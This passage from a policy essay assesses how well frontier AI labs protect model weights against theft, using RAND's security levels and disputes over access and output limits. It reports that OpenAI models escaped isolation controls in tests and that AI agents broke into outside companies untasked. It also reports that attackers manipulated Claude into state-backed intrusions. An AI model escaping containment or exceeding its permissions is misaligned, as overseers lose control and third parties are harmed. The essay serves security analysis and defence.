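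Their hypothetical mandatory regime sorts labs by the computing power they use to train a model. A lab that uses more than 10^26 operations must defend against state attackers, undergo regular government audits and break-in tests, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. If it fails an audit, it gets a deadline to fix the problems, such as 30 days for critical ones, and then faces fines or a temporary halt to training. The standards would roughly match SL3 and SL4, so even this regime wouldn't require SL5.

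The thresholds would also go out of date quickly. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model three years later with about 4 × 10^24 operations. The new model would fall into the middle tier, which requires only baseline standards and a yearly audit. Mitch and colleagues would let the regulator's board set the thresholds, but the board would have to halve them about every eight months to keep up.

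## Where experts disagree, and how far the labs have got

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over details at SL3, where some wanted the level slightly higher or lower and some wanted to add or drop a few measures. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what it would take to stop a state. The most controversial measures were those likely to do the most harm to a lab's productivity, collaboration and culture. Nearly all the experts valued modern, well-run basic infrastructure, because without it a security team can't monitor or control much.

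### How few people should have access

Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless a lab aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

The case for limiting access to the low tens of people rests only partly on the risk that an employee steals the weights. An outsider who gets hold of an employee's laptop and password can pose as that employee, so giving 300 people access creates 300 targets even if all of them are honest.

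The case against a limit of 20 people is that it could make a company hard to run. A week has 168 hours, so a job that someone must cover day and night takes about five full-time people. Twenty people could fill only four such jobs, and a lab that trains and serves several models at once probably has more.

RAND replies that safer interfaces ease the trade-off because they can let most staff use the weights while very few people can copy them. This seems right for most research, but it shifts part of the risk to the engineers who maintain the interfaces, since anyone who can change that code can create a way to copy the weights. The rule that two people must approve such changes therefore matters more as fewer people are allowed to copy the weights.

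Both sides were counting people, but labs now have to think about AI agents too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes internal security tests in which the company's models ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers model weight security in its chapter on misaligned AI, as one of the "blocking interventions" for models the company uses internally.

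An agent that works with an employee's permissions can misuse them as the employee could, and one employee may run many agents. Limiting how many employees have access doesn't address this. Agents therefore strengthen the case for RAND's reply, because an interface that can't leak the weights protects against both people and agents.

### Whether output limits work

Output limits caused what RAND calls a "heated debate". Some experts considered them "incredibly useful" and thought they would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

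*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, states the fact that supporters of limiting outbound data rely on. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no thief can have stolen more than that. This is true whether the thief used a zero-day, a stolen password or a bribe, and few other defenses are so general. But the lab has to count everything that leaves, including disks in people's bags.

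The skeptics' best argument is that compression lets a thief take less data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compression makes theft more feasible, but still calls strict upload limits "one of the most straightforward and effective defenses". If compression makes a theft ten times faster, the lab can compensate by making its limit ten times stricter, as long as its legitimate traffic still fits.

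The paper also considers making weights harder to compress, limiting transfers between parts of the lab's own system, and adding forensic watermarks. These are hidden marks that may help investigators trace a stolen copy, but they don't prevent the theft.

The dispute therefore depends on how small a lab can make its legitimate traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that defenders have an advantage here, because ordinary language compresses much better than weights do. It proposes that a weaker "gateway" model write all replies to users. The gateway would send the strongest model questions that it could answer in very few bits.

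For a 1-terabyte model, RAND's example limit for SL4 works out at about 12,700 bits per second, enough to serve only about ten people at a time. If each request needed only ten bits from the protected model, the same limit would allow more than 1,200 requests a second.

The drawback of this design is lower output quality. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 options, which may be enough to correct a wrong answer from the gateway model, but they can't convey a long program that the gateway model couldn't write itself. A lab that used this design would protect its best model partly by withholding some of its capabilities from customers.

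For now, the supporters are more convincing about research inside a lab, where people can often manage with little output, and the skeptics are more convincing about a public service with millions of users.

Neither side's argument helps much against distillation, which the US agencies warned about in September 2026. A billion tokens of answers are about 4.5 gigabytes of plain text, less than a tenth of the output the SL4 example would allow in a year.

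### What would stop a state

RAND's experts disagreed most on this question. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker. At the other, some claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

The first view has some merit, because even the most capable states rarely mount top-priority operations, and a lab at SL3 has removed most of the easy ways in. But SL3 leaves out defenses against several methods that only states are likely to use, such as getting an agent hired.

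According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic told investors before its November stock market listing that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more. Some of these applicants may be ordinary fraudsters. The company also warned that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

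Supporters of the second view can point to RAND's observation that most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. RAND also cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure, and infers that those industries' security isn't enough to keep foreign states out consistently.

Even so, a defense can be worth having even if a determined state could beat it. The top cyber powers can run OC4 operations routinely but only a handful of OC5 operations, and a lab at SL4 would force a state to use one of those few. The state might well do so for an important enough model, but it would have to give up another target. Doubts about whether SL5 could stop an OC5 operation are therefore a poor reason for a lab to stop at SL3.

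### Attackers with AI

RAND scored what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and warned that the scores described "current feasibility" and might change substantially. AI models that can hack are the most obvious reason they might change.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions with minimal human oversight. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the hackers were Chinese and state-sponsored. They targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them, and AI agents did up to 90 percent of the work. At 90 percent, ten people could do the work of 100, and those are the headcounts RAND gives for OC3 and OC4.

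By September 2026 Anthropic was making a broader claim, which CyberScoop summarized as AI having removed the skill advantage that once set state hackers apart from lone criminals. The cases included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) attributes most of the danger to attackers working faster, at larger scale and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack, and less of it to the discovery of new flaws. The attackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Anthropic's Mythos models.

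The labs' own accidents are more direct evidence. On July 31, 2026, Reuters reported that Claude models had breached the systems of three companies. It also reported that the OpenAI agent behind the Hugging Face break-in had compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI says nobody had instructed its agents to target Hugging Face. These incidents show that models can break into real companies, but they are weaker evidence of how models would do against a system built to SL3.

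Anthropic's claim about skill looks too strong for RAND's full list of attack vectors. It fits the digital ones, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing credentials. Planting an employee or tampering with hardware in a factory still takes people, money and patience, and an armed break-in is much easier with a government's protection. States can also use AI.

The five classes therefore still describe attackers' resources, but the 2024 scores for the weaker attackers are probably too low. If an amateur's score for finding and exploiting a zero-day rose from 1 to 2, RAND's method would move the first defenses against zero-days from SL2 down to SL1. The scores of OC4 and OC5 for this vector can't rise, because they were already 5, the maximum.

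A lab system that exactly meets the 2024 benchmark for SL3 might have stopped a criminal syndicate in 2024 but could fail against the same syndicate in 2026.

Defenders can use the same models. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to be able to find zero-days itself, and AI makes that cheaper. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may help defenders more than attackers. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to an Axios report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell AI tools for defense and so stand to gain from the warning, but the summer's incidents support it.

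### Whether labs will act unprompted

The optimists can point to plenty of voluntary security work. Constantin describes much of it, drawing on a *Financial Times* investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off parts of its offices.

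Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council. Meta's lab for the most advanced AI has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Most of these measures cost money but don't hinder research much. They also protect conversations and ideas at least as much as they protect weights, since a turnstile doesn't limit who can copy a file over the network.

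The *Financial Times* published a less flattering account on December 4, 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has examined the two labs' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to defend against a state like China.

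The story appeared two days after the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Someone who stole a model that can make such discoveries might be able to repeat them.

Rosen also said that better security would require labs to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow their research, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These are the measures a lab has the most reason to postpone while its rivals postpone them too.

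Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND drew on advice from both her and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, for its security scale, and thanks them in the study.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government should treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Rosen wants agencies to give labs access to classified threat assessments and specialist help.

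OpenAI says that governments should require AI developers to secure the systems they control. This request is general and doesn't commit the company to SL4. But it makes sense for a lab to support a rule that it wouldn't follow alone, because the rule would slow its competitors too. The evidence so far suggests that labs will pay for guards, vetting and experienced staff without a law, but will probably adopt measures that slow down research only if a law requires them.

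### What the ratings can show

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal notes that Reuters couldn't independently verify the story and that neither lab immediately answered its requests for comment.

The objection is serious for a precise rating, because much of SL3 is invisible from outside, including how many copies of the weights exist, who can read them, and whether the two security layers are really independent. An outside assessor could rate a lab too low by missing good defenses, or too high by missing a forgotten copy of the weights. Without inside access, an assessor can't reliably distinguish a lab at SL3 from one just below it.

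This objection is much weaker against the conclusion that a state could get in, because Anthropic says something similar. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the company's security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, as not good enough. Sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of new zero-days are "out of scope" for the current safeguards. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets the higher standard and that it is investing heavily to get there.

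The exclusion of insiders also matters for SL3, which is meant to stop them. A disgruntled senior researcher is surely a sophisticated insider. If Anthropic's safeguards don't cover such a person, the company doesn't meet part of SL3, so "just below" is a fair description by its own account. OpenAI's rating has less support because it rests on the newspaper's sources and Rosen's judgment.

A lab can meet its own security standard and still fall short of RAND's. RAND designed its security levels to fit the voluntary frameworks in which companies promise stronger security for more capable models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In 2024 RAND found that these frameworks did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its security benchmarks as a rough blueprint. But each company decides which attackers its standard covers.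 Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name, and meeting one doesn't show that a lab meets the other.

The benchmarks aren't a standard, but RAND says they can help show whether a lab consistently falls short of what experts would expect at a given level. A low rating based on many missing measures is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than a high rating is of safety, because a lab could adopt every listed measure and still have one badly configured server.

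The phrase "just below SL3" also doesn't specify how large the gap is. A lab might lack a few minor measures, or one whose absence undermines the rest. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong on the list than about which matter most.

A single grade for a whole company also fits the scale badly, because RAND defined its levels for individual systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the grade applies to the labs and not their models. A lab could keep an unreleased model on an isolated network while serving an older one to the public with much weaker protection. A more useful assessment would rate each system separately, with access to its internal design, and test it against attackers who have current AI models.
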